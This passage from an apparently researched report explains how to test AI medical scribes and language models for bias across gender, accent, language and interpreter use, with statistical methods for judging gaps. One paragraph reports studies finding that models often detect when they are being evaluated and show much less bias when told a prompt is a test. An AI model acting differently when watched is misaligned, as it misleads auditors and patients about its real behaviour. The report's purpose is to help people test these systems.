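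Notes from the same version of a transcript can vary, as the models' pain ratings did. *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) describes an earlier test that ran ChatGPT 4 three times on each input to check for this. More repeats can't make up for too few transcripts. The same clinicians should review both versions, because a stricter reviewer will find more errors.

### Gender in care records from London

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) reports a test of this kind on real records. The records were descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers in a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. Rickman selected texts of 200 to 500 words and removed those where changing the gender would make the situation no longer comparable, such as texts about domestic violence or a mastectomy.

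Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling and punctuation of each text, then wrote a version with the person's gender swapped. Rickman kept a pair only if both texts had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. The models were Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019, and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both small models from 2024.

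Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference in tone, topics or individual words. T5 and BART showed some differences, and Gemma showed the most. The table shows how many times some words appeared in Gemma's summaries.

| Words | Women's summaries | Men's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
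| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The word "text" was more common for women because Gemma often began women's summaries by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs". It more often began men's summaries with the man himself. "Despite" appeared in sentences about how well women were managing. In one pair, Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man living alone had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". About the woman with the same record, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

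Gemma could have been inventing illnesses for men or omitting real ones for women. To find out, Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms. All the models together invented only 18 diagnoses, 11 for women and seven for men, so omissions in the women's summaries explain most of the gap.

### Why the men's summaries sounded more negative

Rickman also used sentiment analysis software, which scores how positive or negative a text sounds. Two tools, Regard and SiEBERT, rated Gemma's summaries as more negative for men, by an average of 0.007 and 0.042 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who looked only at these scores might conclude that Gemma was biased against men.

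The content of the summaries suggests that women were worse off. Gemma's summary for one man listed treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but the matching summary for a woman mentioned only "subsequent health complications". A list of illnesses probably sounds more negative than a vague phrase, but it is more useful to someone deciding how much care a person needs. Rickman is concerned that women could receive less care as a result, although the study didn't test whether the two summaries would lead care workers to make different decisions.

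The tests on the counts of health terms may overstate how certain the gaps are, because they treated every word as independent even though the models had summarised each record many times. The gaps were also modest, at about 5% for physical health terms and 8% for mental health terms. But Rickman's analysis of individual words compared summaries of the same record, and a repeat with around 400 synthetic records found a similar pattern in Gemma and no significant gender differences in Llama 3.

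The swapping could also have affected the result. Of the 617 original texts, 361 were about women, so more of the men's versions had been through the extra rewriting. If Llama 3 had replaced one word with another while swapping the gender, the sentence would still have had the right number of words. A tester can check whether the swapping had an effect by analysing the texts originally about women separately from those originally about men. Llama 3 also prepared the texts for its own test, which is better avoided.

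Llama 3's good result may not carry over to other tasks. Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia. Summarising a social worker's account is also different from turning a conversation into a note, so a hospital can't use this result to choose a scribe.

Some differences matter even if they are too rare to be statistically significant. BART wrote that one woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but left this out of the matching man's summary. Across all its summaries, it used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men. That could be chance, but a single such sentence could affect how a care worker sees someone, so clinicians should read some of the pairs of summaries as well as the totals.

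### Measuring tools can be biased too

Rickman planned to use a third sentiment tool, based on a model called DistilBERT. Before using it on the summaries, Rickman tried it on the original texts and their gender-swapped versions. It gave them significantly different scores even though only the gender had changed. Rickman dropped the tool because it could have shown a gender gap in the main test even when the summaries were equally good.

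The two remaining tools, Regard and SiEBERT, passed this check, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.09. As the summaries got longer, Regard's scores became more positive and SiEBERT's became more negative. SiEBERT was trained on reviews and social media posts, where "terminal" or "discharge" may have little to do with medicine. Counts of facts and specific phrases are easier to interpret than these scores.

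When a language model judges the notes, it needs the same check. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026), for example, follows Rickman's method but has language models look for differences between discharge summaries about men and women. To check such a model, a tester can take a finished note, change only the patient's gender and have the model score both copies. If the copies for one gender consistently score higher, the tester can remove gender from all notes before the model judges them, or use human reviewers.

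### Hostile remarks in the consultation

Oxendine and colleagues (2025), at the software company Oracle, tested whether prejudice in a conversation affects the note. They added stereotyped or hostile remarks to sets of 93 and 47 dialogues, varying the race, age or gender involved. This test is harsher than changing "Mr" to "Mrs", and it measures something different, because the remarks add content for the model to handle.

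The gaps they reported are small in absolute terms. A rise of 5.4 percentage points among 93 dialogues is only five dialogues. If 10% of notes had some problem regardless of the patient's group, two sets of 93 notes would differ by at least five faulty notes about a quarter of the time by chance. Researchers would have to repeat the test many times to show that the remarks had caused such a rise.

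Another weakness is that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the remarks and some of the notes, then judged all the notes. If it failed to detect a subtle stereotype when writing a note, it could easily miss the same one when judging. It might also rate notes in its own style more highly. Human reviewers could check a sample of the judgements, including some for notes in which GPT-4o had found no problem.

### Group effects and sensitivity to any rewording

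A model may change its output after any edit, even one unrelated to the patient's group. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender should not matter. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When the researchers instead reworded one sentence in each question, changing about as much text as the gender swap had, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Most of the apparent effect of gender may therefore have been sensitivity to rewording.

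For a larger DeepSeek model, the figures were 7.4% after a gender swap and 6.0% after rewording, a small but statistically significant difference. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models change their answers after a neutral edit.

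A control should use neutral rewording that changes about as much text as the group marker does, because repeating the same prompt is not enough. When Yang and colleagues tested two Llama models on 100 patient cases, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated runs of the original text, but 12 of those 14 no longer stood out against neutral rewording. The amount of rewording also matters. On one question, a Llama model changed its answer in 6% of cases when the researchers reworded 5% of the text, and in 14% when they reworded 60%.

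In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 medical exam questions and tested six models. Of 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the answers to the original questions. But they did not measure how often a neutral phrase changed the answers, and they ran the models at a setting that lets answers vary between runs.

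Some of the added phrases also contradicted the case. One question about a 25-year-old woman with double vision began by calling her a 45-year-old White man. MedGemma, Google's medical model, changed its answer for four of the six phrases added to this question, but the contradictory details may have caused those changes. Purkayastha and colleagues describe their method as a stress test that can't isolate the effect of race or sex.

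Their term "counterfactual fragility" refers to a different test, in which they asked each model to find the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. In one successful attempt, MedGemma raised the patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. A failure suggests that the model is poor at identifying which facts determine the answer, but it is not evidence of bias between groups or of sensitivity to rewording.

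A scribe test can compare all three kinds of change. Suppose a tester has 100 transcripts in which the patient mentions an important symptom, and counts the pairs of notes in which only one note includes it:

| Pair of notes | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|
| The same transcript twice | 6 |
| Original and reworded transcript | 11 |
| Woman's and man's transcript | 12 |

Changing the gender makes the notes differ about as often as rewording does. But the tester should also check the direction of the differences. If the symptom is missing from the woman's note in 10 of the 12 pairs and from the man's in 2, gender may still matter. If gender made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

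Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen models whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject to a woman consistently shifted the models away from "professor", lowering its odds by about 40%. The models usually gave one occupation such high odds that this shift rarely changed the answer. For the larger model, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did.

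Rickman had no reworded control, but general sensitivity to rewording probably doesn't explain Gemma's result. That sensitivity would likely make some women's summaries vaguer and others more direct, whereas Gemma's differences consistently leaned in one direction.

Rewording a medical case can change its meaning, which weakens the control. If "severe pain" becomes "bad pain", a different note may be justified, and the control will make the effect of gender look smaller than it is. Clinicians should approve the reworded transcripts before the test. A result that doesn't exceed the control doesn't prove there is no bias, especially with only 100 cases.

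### Evidence on newer models

The published tests of newer models focus mainly on medical decisions. *One note in three* did test notes from three scribes in use, but the researchers gave the scribes no information about patients' demographics, so the results can't show whether the scribes treat groups differently.

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose treatments for patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. The researchers made 128 versions of each case by varying characteristics such as name, age, gender and race. They also varied how much stigmatising language the notes contained. For example, they changed "still has 10/10 pain" to say that the patient was "insisting" on that score.

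The patient's demographics had much less effect than the stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence was enough to change the models' decisions, usually towards less intensive care. Wording that cast doubt on the patient had the largest effect on treatment.

Part of this contrast may come from the size of the edits. Some stigmatising versions changed 21 passages, while changing race or gender affected only a few words. The study had no neutral rewording of similar length for comparison. But the decisions moved in a consistent direction, which random sensitivity to rewording would not explain. This is another reason to count judgemental wording in a scribe's notes, since it could affect software that reads them later. The study can't show how often these models would choose such words themselves.

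### What the test can miss

Patients rarely state their race during a consultation. If a tester adds "As a Black woman, I've had this cough for a week", the sentence sounds unnatural and may make the model unusually careful. A name is more natural but can also suggest age or class. If the scribe receives the patient's details from the medical record, the tester should change them there.

Rewriting the patient's words in her own dialect brings them closer to real speech, but it changes much more of the text. The control then needs a similar amount of rewording, and speakers of the dialect should confirm that both versions mean the same thing.

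Excluding cases that can't be swapped also leaves gaps. *EQUITRIAGE* left 22 cases out of its paired comparisons, and Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence. A test that excludes pregnancy, prostate disease and domestic violence can't show how a scribe handles them, and bias there could do serious harm. The tester should report how many cases were excluded and why, then check the notes for those cases directly against the transcripts.

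Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell when they are being evaluated. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all of them. That study measured bias from the models' own values, so the effect on bias between patient groups could differ. Most of the models showed little sign of suspecting a test unless the researchers told them.

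A tester can reduce this risk by using realistic transcripts, with interruptions and small talk, and by never showing the model both versions in one session. Even then, a typed transcript leaves out the patient's voice and the noise in the room. A scribe could write equally good notes for both versions of a typed transcript and still omit more of what some patients say in the clinic than others.

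## Testing a scribe in whole consultations and in use

Testing the whole scribe, from the recording to the signed note, can show whether speech recognition errors end up in patients' records. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Taylor Anderson and colleagues traced such errors. They played recordings of 14 acted consultations from a laptop to a phone about a foot away in a quiet room. Five scribes wrote notes, and four also produced transcripts, which the researchers compared with professional transcripts. They counted only the transcript errors that could matter to the note, then checked which had affected it.

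The transcripts contained an average of 13.9 such errors per consultation, and about one in five (19.5%) reached the note.

| Scribe | Transcript errors per consultation | Share of those errors that reached the note | Key facts missing or wrong in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 21.1% | 16.7% |
| B | 6.3 | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| C | 20.9 | 15.6% | 22.1% |
| D | 22.1 | 25.7% | 23.3% |

More accurate transcripts did not guarantee more accurate notes. Scribe B's transcripts had less than a third as many errors as scribe D's, but almost the same share of key facts was wrong in both scribes' notes. Only about one transcript error per consultation reached scribe B's notes, so the scribe must have left out most of the missing facts when it drafted the notes.

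The scribes sometimes recorded the wrong gender for a patient, or invented remarks about the patient's memory or use of medicines. *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?* reports interviews about an earlier scribe, in which a doctor recalled that it could confuse the gender of women with lower voices. Such an error may affect one small group far more than others, so testers should count it separately.

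Anderson and colleagues did not compare groups of patients, so they can't show whether language models repair everyone's transcripts equally well. *Accents Still Confuse AI* is somewhat encouraging. Fatapour and colleagues found that two versions of Whisper made more errors with clinical speech from non-native English speakers, but that GPT-4o restored the lost accuracy when it corrected the transcripts. However, a model corrects transcripts by predicting the most likely wording, so its corrections can be fluent but wrong.

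Suppose transcripts contain ten important errors per consultation for one group and 15 for another. If 20% of the errors reach the note in both groups, each note will contain two errors for the first group and three for the second. The gap is smaller, but the second group still has 50% more errors. The model may also repair a smaller share of the errors when a transcript has many, because it has fewer correct words to guess from. If 30% of the second group's errors reach the note, each note will contain 4.5, more than twice as many as the first group's. A tester should therefore calculate the share of errors that reach the note separately for each group.

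### Accents and speech impairments in acted consultations

Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested one scribe with seven accents, including a neutral synthetic voice for comparison. They turned transcripts of five acted consultations into scripts and had different voices speak them, so the words stayed the same. The number of errors in the notes did not differ significantly between patients' accents (p = 0.851) or doctors' accents (p = 0.98). Most errors were omissions.

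Because the words were identical, differences in what patients said could neither create nor hide a gap. But the test covered only 70 consultations, according to *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, an account of the published study. There were 14 versions of each script and five consultations per version. A comparison of two voices would very probably detect an accent that tripled the average number of errors, from 2.5 to 7.5 per note, but it would detect a doubling only about half the time, even if the notes varied only by chance.

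The result also applies mainly to clear speech. Most of the voices were synthetic, although the researchers also recorded human speakers with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents and found similar error totals. Fixed scripts can't show how the scribe handles patients who use dialect grammar or switch languages. Other scribes may do worse, since the same research group's earlier comparison, *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, found large differences between products.

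Draper and colleagues also had an actor play patients with five personality types. The median number of errors ranged from 1.5 for conscientious patients to 3.5 for extraverted ones, but there were only four consultations for each personality type and the differences were not significant. Extraverted patients may also say more, which gives a scribe more to leave out.

The scribe recognised nearly every word from speakers with a cleft palate, but far fewer from speakers with phonological impairment, who replace or leave out sounds in regular patterns (p < 0.001). It also made many errors with articulation disorders. The researchers tested only the transcripts because the recordings were not medical conversations, so the results can't show how many of these errors would reach a note. But a language model can hardly restore a symptom if most of the words describing it are missing.

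An experiment by Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration also included accents. Eleven scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five acted primary care visits. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 30 raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or a scribe had written them. The table shows the scores out of 50 from Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026).

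| Visit | Human notes | Scribes' notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain, both speakers masked | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy visit, patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient, both speakers with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The scribes came closest to the human notes in the two visits with accents, where the differences were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that accents are harmless, because nobody recorded the same visits without them. If an accent made both the scribes and the clinicians miss something, the difference between their notes could still be small. The visits also covered different problems, and each score is an average over 11 scribes, so it could hide one that handled accents badly.

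Raters also scored the scribes' notes 0.7 points lower out of five on freedom from bias. The lower score may reflect poor wording in individual notes, but the published scores don't show whether the scribes' notes were worse for some groups of patients than for others.

Neither experiment contradicts the gaps found in speech recognition between accents, or between Black and White speakers. A gap in the transcript may shrink in the note, but these tests are too small to show that it disappears. In the example above, a gap of five transcript errors became a gap of one error in the note. A test would need about 40 consultations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two and three errors per note, and it would need more if the notes varied for other reasons. Draper and colleagues used five consultations per voice, and the accents they tested did not include African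 American English. The recordings of nurses' home visits, in which speech recognition did worse for Black patients, also contained real conversation, which is usually harder to transcribe than a script.

### When an interpreter makes a mistake

In an interpreted consultation, a scribe receives each statement in two languages, and the two versions may not agree. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues wrote five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting errors in total. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted them out, and the researchers played the recordings to two scribes in August 2025. The table shows how many of the errors ended up in the notes.

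| Words that the interpreter changed | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's or parent's | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Clinician's | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Some cases were hard to classify. In one consultation, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter mentioned only the blood. The patient answered "No", and both notes recorded that the patient had denied black stools. The researchers counted this as an interpreter error that reached the note. Excluding such cases gives nine errors for scribe A and 11 for scribe B, still with many more errors from patients' words than from clinicians'.

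One possible reason is that the clinician's English was in the recording, so the scribes could use it instead of the interpreter's Spanish. But a note that correctly records the doctor's words can hide a misunderstanding. In another consultation, the doctor recommended two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six hours, so the researchers did not count an error. The patient could still have taken 12 tablets a day instead of eight, which is enough to risk liver damage. The next doctor would see only the correct instruction in the note.

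Scribe A recovered two details that the interpreter had left out, including a patient's wheezing. A doctor who spoke no Spanish would have had to rely on the interpreter for everything the patient said. Scribes that can process both languages could therefore produce more accurate notes than a doctor in some of these consultations.

The errors were planted, so the results can't show how often this happens in a clinic. Rabotin and colleagues had only the finished notes, so they couldn't tell whether a scribe had misheard the Spanish or ignored it. A hospital that repeats the test should also ask for the transcripts. It needs a bilingual clinician to compare the notes with the patient's original words, because someone checking them against the interpreter's English would accept the interpreter's mistakes as correct.

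### Scribes in everyday use

According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations of scribes have mainly covered English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations. For *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026), van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues observed 535 consultations with 12 GPs in the Netherlands, about half of them after the GPs had started using a scribe. They interviewed 48 patients about their experience, including whether the scribe made it harder to discuss sensitive subjects, and found no differences by age, ethnic background or education. The interviews did not assess whether the notes were equally accurate across these groups.

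The interviews are limited evidence even about comfort. Most of the patients interviewed were highly educated and had a Western background, and the researchers did not invite some patients because of a language barrier.

The GPs did report poorer summaries when patients switched between languages or when several people took part. The researchers had no reference notes to check this against, but clinicians elsewhere have described similar problems. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, eight clinicians linked errors to accents or unclear audio. Others said scribes had attributed relatives' or interpreters' words to the patient, and one note recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's.

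Doctors' decisions about when to use the scribe may also make service unequal. In Stanford's emergency department, doctors made this choice for each patient. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,344 adult visits there between February 2025 and March 2026. Doctors used a scribe in 18.2% of them. The rates below come from the study's counts of patients with and without a scribe.

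| Patients | Visits with a scribe | All visits | Rate of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 1,470 | 7,920 | 18.6% |
| Spanish speakers | 335 | 1,924 | 17.4% |
| Speakers of other languages | 76 | 500 | 15.2% |
| No interpreter needed | 1,512 | 8,157 | 18.5% |
| Interpreter needed | 369 | 2,187 | 16.9% |
| Second-highest urgency level | 119 | 1,042 | 11.4% |
| Arrived by ambulance | 70 | 752 | 9.3% |

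Doctors used the scribe slightly less often when a patient needed an interpreter. If the visits were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Doctors used the scribe in 39.7% of video visits but only 9.6% of visits in the main treatment rooms, so where patients were seen could explain some of the difference between visits with and without interpreters. These results show little sign that doctors routinely switch scribes off when someone is interpreting, although other hospitals may differ.

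Urgency made a bigger difference. Patients seen with a scribe were also slightly younger, with a median age of 38 compared with 41. A hospital that tested only the recordings doctors chose to make would have relatively few from its sickest patients. These figures don't show whether the notes were equally good for everyone, because the study measured the length of the notes and the time doctors spent on them, but not their accuracy.

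### Does the clinician's review remove bias?

Clinicians catch and correct many errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review, cites research in which human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be harder to catch than mistakes that appear in the note.

Doctors also vary widely in how much they edit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot with 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. In the 960 notes with editing data, they changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. One doctor changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. If the doctors who edit least work in a clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients, those patients will have more uncorrected notes even if the drafts are equally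 good for everyone.

Doctors in the pilot assessed 356 drafts and reported omissions in 64 of them (18%), but possible bias in only four. Because they reviewed notes one at a time, they could easily miss that the scribe left more out for one group than another.

A nearly finished draft may lead doctors to write less themselves. In the Dutch study, final notes contained about 20% fewer examination findings and measurements when GPs used the scribe. The scribe often failed to summarise the examination because the GPs had not described it aloud, so they had to type it in. Van Linschoten and colleagues suspect that the GPs put less effort into typing it in than they would have into writing the whole note.

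Patients can catch errors that doctors miss. Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, described a woman, herself a health professional, whose AI summary wrongly said she had demyelination, a form of serious nerve damage. A patient who didn't know the term would be less likely to notice such a mistake.

Clinicians rarely seem to edit drafts for tone. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, analysed 713 edits to 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of these edits, 40.0% involved tests and procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines, and 8.8% names, pronouns and other personal details. Only 3.1% changed how polite or empathetic the note sounded. Clinicians may still have corrected bias through other edits, for example by adding a missing symptom.

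Editing may also add judgemental wording. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 drafts of note sections with the final versions at the same institution, using a list of 251 potentially stigmatising terms. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final sections. Editing added listed terms to 4,074 sections that had none and removed all listed terms from 2,371.

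Those percentages greatly overstate how much of the wording was stigmatising. The table shows how often some of the terms appeared.

| Term | Drafts | Final sections |
|---|---|---|
| "Control" | 6,935 | 6,404 |
| "Believes" | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| "Failure" | 1,507 | 1,663 |
| "States" | 360 | 1,674 |
| "Apparently" | 38 at most | 1,148 |

"Control" accounts for more than a third of the hits in the drafts, and doctors use it in harmless phrases such as "blood pressure under good control". "Failure" can be part of "heart failure". Even "non-alcoholic", which appears in the name of a liver disease, was among the 30 most common terms in the drafts.

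The comparison between drafts and final notes is more informative, because the researchers applied the same list to both. But most of the net increase came from "states" and "apparently". "The patient states that the pain is worse" may be a neutral report, while "he apparently took his tablets" could express doubt or mean that the doctor had not checked. Clearer examples also became more common. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and they added "poor historian" 11 times. These are small numbers among 66,297 sections, but each addition could affect how the next doctor sees a patient.

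The study is good evidence that clinicians' edits don't reliably remove judgemental wording, but weak evidence that the edits make notes more stigmatising overall. It can't show whether editing creates or widens a gap between patient groups, because Zhou and colleagues did not report results by race, age or any other patient characteristic. In their own notes, clinicians have cast doubt on Black patients more often than on White patients, so their edits might bring that pattern back into a neutral draft. A hospital can check this by counting the terms that clinicians add and remove for each group, and reading them in context.

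The Irvine studies compared drafts with final notes, but not with recordings. Anderson, commenting on Reddy's study, told Federal Practitioner that research had not examined the accuracy of the edited notes that go into patients' charts. To measure that accuracy, a tester needs the recording, the draft and the signed note from each consultation. The tester can then count the errors the clinician corrected, missed or introduced for each group.

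Doctors' review can make notes more accurate for everyone and still widen the relative gap between groups. Suppose drafts contain an average of two errors for English speakers and four for patients with interpreters. If doctors correct 75% of the errors for English speakers but only 50% for patients with interpreters, the signed notes will average 0.5 errors for the first group and two for the second. Notes for patients with interpreters will then have four times as many errors as those for English speakers, up from twice as many in the drafts.

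## Judging whether a gap is real and finding its cause

Suppose a hospital reviews 150 consultations with English speakers and 150 with Spanish speakers, and finds that its AI scribe omitted 10% of the relevant facts for English speakers and 16% for Spanish speakers. The scribe may be at fault, but the 6-percentage-point gap could also come from chance, from differences in the kinds of consultation, or from reviewers being stricter with one group's notes. It makes sense to check these explanations in that order before looking for a fault in the scribe, because ruling out chance takes only a calculation, while tracing a fault can take weeks of transcription.

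### Could chance produce the gap?

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true gap. If the hospital repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. With ten facts per consultation and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the interval here runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 40 consultations per group, it would run from −0.4 to 12.4 points. The true gap could then be zero or very large, so the hospital couldn't report the result as evidence of fairness.

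A real gap can still be too small to matter. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) recommends setting a tolerable limit in advance and comparing it with the lower end of a one-sided confidence interval. In the example, that lower bound is about 3.2 points. With a limit of 2 points, the hospital would have good evidence that the scribe exceeds it. With a limit of 5 points, it would have evidence of a gap but not of an unacceptable one. The paper uses this strict standard for formal findings and a more sensitive test for early warnings. A hospital could also require strong evidence before it cancels a contract, but less before it asks doctors to check some drafts more carefully.

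The more comparisons a hospital makes, the more false alarms it should expect. Testing eight groups on five measures takes 40 comparisons. If the scribe works equally well for every group and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital should expect two false alarms on average. If the comparisons are also independent, the chance of at least one is 87%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can miss many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to subgroups in three steps:

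1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its rank ÷ the number of comparisons × 0.05.
3. Flag that comparison and every one above it in the list.

Suppose another hospital compares six languages with English:

| Rank | Language | p-value | Cut-off | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somali | 0.004 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 2 | Bengali | 0.019 | 0.0167 | Yes |
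| 3 | Vietnamese | 0.022 | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 4 | Polish | 0.041 | 0.0333 | No |
| 5 | Arabic | 0.270 | 0.0417 | No |
| 6 | French | 0.600 | 0.0500 | No |

Vietnamese is the last language whose p-value is within its cut-off, so the procedure flags Somali, Bengali and Vietnamese, even though Bengali misses its own cut-off. Without a correction, the hospital would also have flagged Polish. With the Bonferroni correction, it would have flagged only Somali.

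Groups in a fairness test often overlap, since a patient can be both a woman and over 75. According to *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), the procedure works in large samples if the groups don't overlap, or if they do and the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a note contains a serious error. The hospital has to count every comparison it made, including the ones it doesn't plan to report.

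### Did the groups have different kinds of consultation?

Researchers use the term case mix for differences in the patients and consultations that each group contains. Spanish speakers might have longer visits, more medicines to discuss or noisier rooms. Suppose the 300 consultations were divided like this:

| Room | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Facts omitted in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
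| Quiet | 125 | 50 | 8% |
| Noisy | 25 | 100 | 20% |

The overall rates are still 10% and 16%, but English and Spanish speakers in the same kind of room have the same rate, so noise explains the whole difference.

Noise can do this even when the transcript looks almost as good as before. Jiang and colleagues also had a language model write up the transcripts from their noise test. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of outputs that an AI judge rated unsafe, from 13.6%. In one example, the distance a patient could climb before getting breathless changed from three or four flights of stairs to "three or four steps".

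Explaining a gap does not always justify it. If Spanish speakers get worse notes because their clinic is noisy, the gap is still real, but the explanation changes the remedy. A better microphone may help more than a model trained on more Spanish.

Comparing like with like is harder when the groups differ in several ways. Analysts often use a statistical model to estimate how much of a gap these differences explain, but the answer can depend on which group they start from. Suppose the rooms are divided as before, but noise now raises omissions from 8% to 14% for English speakers and from 8% to 20% for Spanish speakers. The overall rates are 9% and 16%, a gap of 7 points. Giving Spanish speakers the English speakers' mix of rooms would lower their rate by 6 points, while giving English speakers the Spanish speakers' mix would raise theirs by only 3. The difference in room noise therefore explains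 either 6 or 3 of the 7 points.

Changing the reference group can even reverse the direction of the explained difference. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* The death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher among men than women. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 points of the gap. With men as the reference group, the same differences predicted a death rate 0.7 points lower among men, although that estimate could be due to chance. More complex models did not solve the problem, and Quintero and colleagues advise reporting both calculations.

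A hospital should also avoid adjustments that hide the problem it wants to find. Suppose the scribe does badly when someone interprets. Comparing English speakers only with Spanish speakers who need no interpreter could make the gap disappear, but patients who need interpreters would still have faulty notes. It is better to report the full gap first and then show how each adjustment changes it.

### Could the reviewers produce the gap?

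*One note in three*, the August 2026 audit of 565 notes from three scribes, shows how much an error rate depends on the reviewer. An AI model proposed possible errors, and two AI reviewers, one of them the same model that had proposed the errors, tried to refute them. At least one error survived in just under a third of the notes. The researchers then took 1,295 of the proposed errors and changed only the instruction to one of the reviewers. That reviewer upheld 9.3% of them when told to reject any error it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

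The share of the 115 notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A second AI model with the same strict instruction found errors in 54.8% of the notes. Human checks did not settle which standard was right, because of the errors they saw, two clinicians between them upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed ones but also judged all 13 rejected ones to be genuine.

The instruction also affected comparisons between scribes. Under the strict standard, the reviewers upheld about 4.5 times as large a share of proposed errors for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient standard, the ratio was only 1.2, and two products swapped places in the ranking. The researchers sell evaluation tools, although they used none in the study. They did not compare groups of patients or look for stigmatising language, but their results show how a hospital could create a gap by accident. If one of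 the two strict AI reviewers had checked only English speakers' notes and the other only Spanish speakers' notes, a gap of 27 percentage points could have appeared even if the notes were equally good.

Even a single reviewer can create a gap by making different mistakes in different groups. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a formula that applies here:

measured gap = true gap + (reviewer's net error in group A − reviewer's net error in group B)

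The net error is the share of all notes that the reviewer wrongly flags minus the share that contain an error the reviewer misses. Suppose 10% of notes in each group contain a serious error, and the reviewer catches 90% of those. The reviewer also wrongly flags 3% of the correct notes about English speakers and 10% of the correct notes about Spanish speakers. The measured error rates are then 11.7% and 18.0%, a gap of 6.3 points, even though the true rates are equal.

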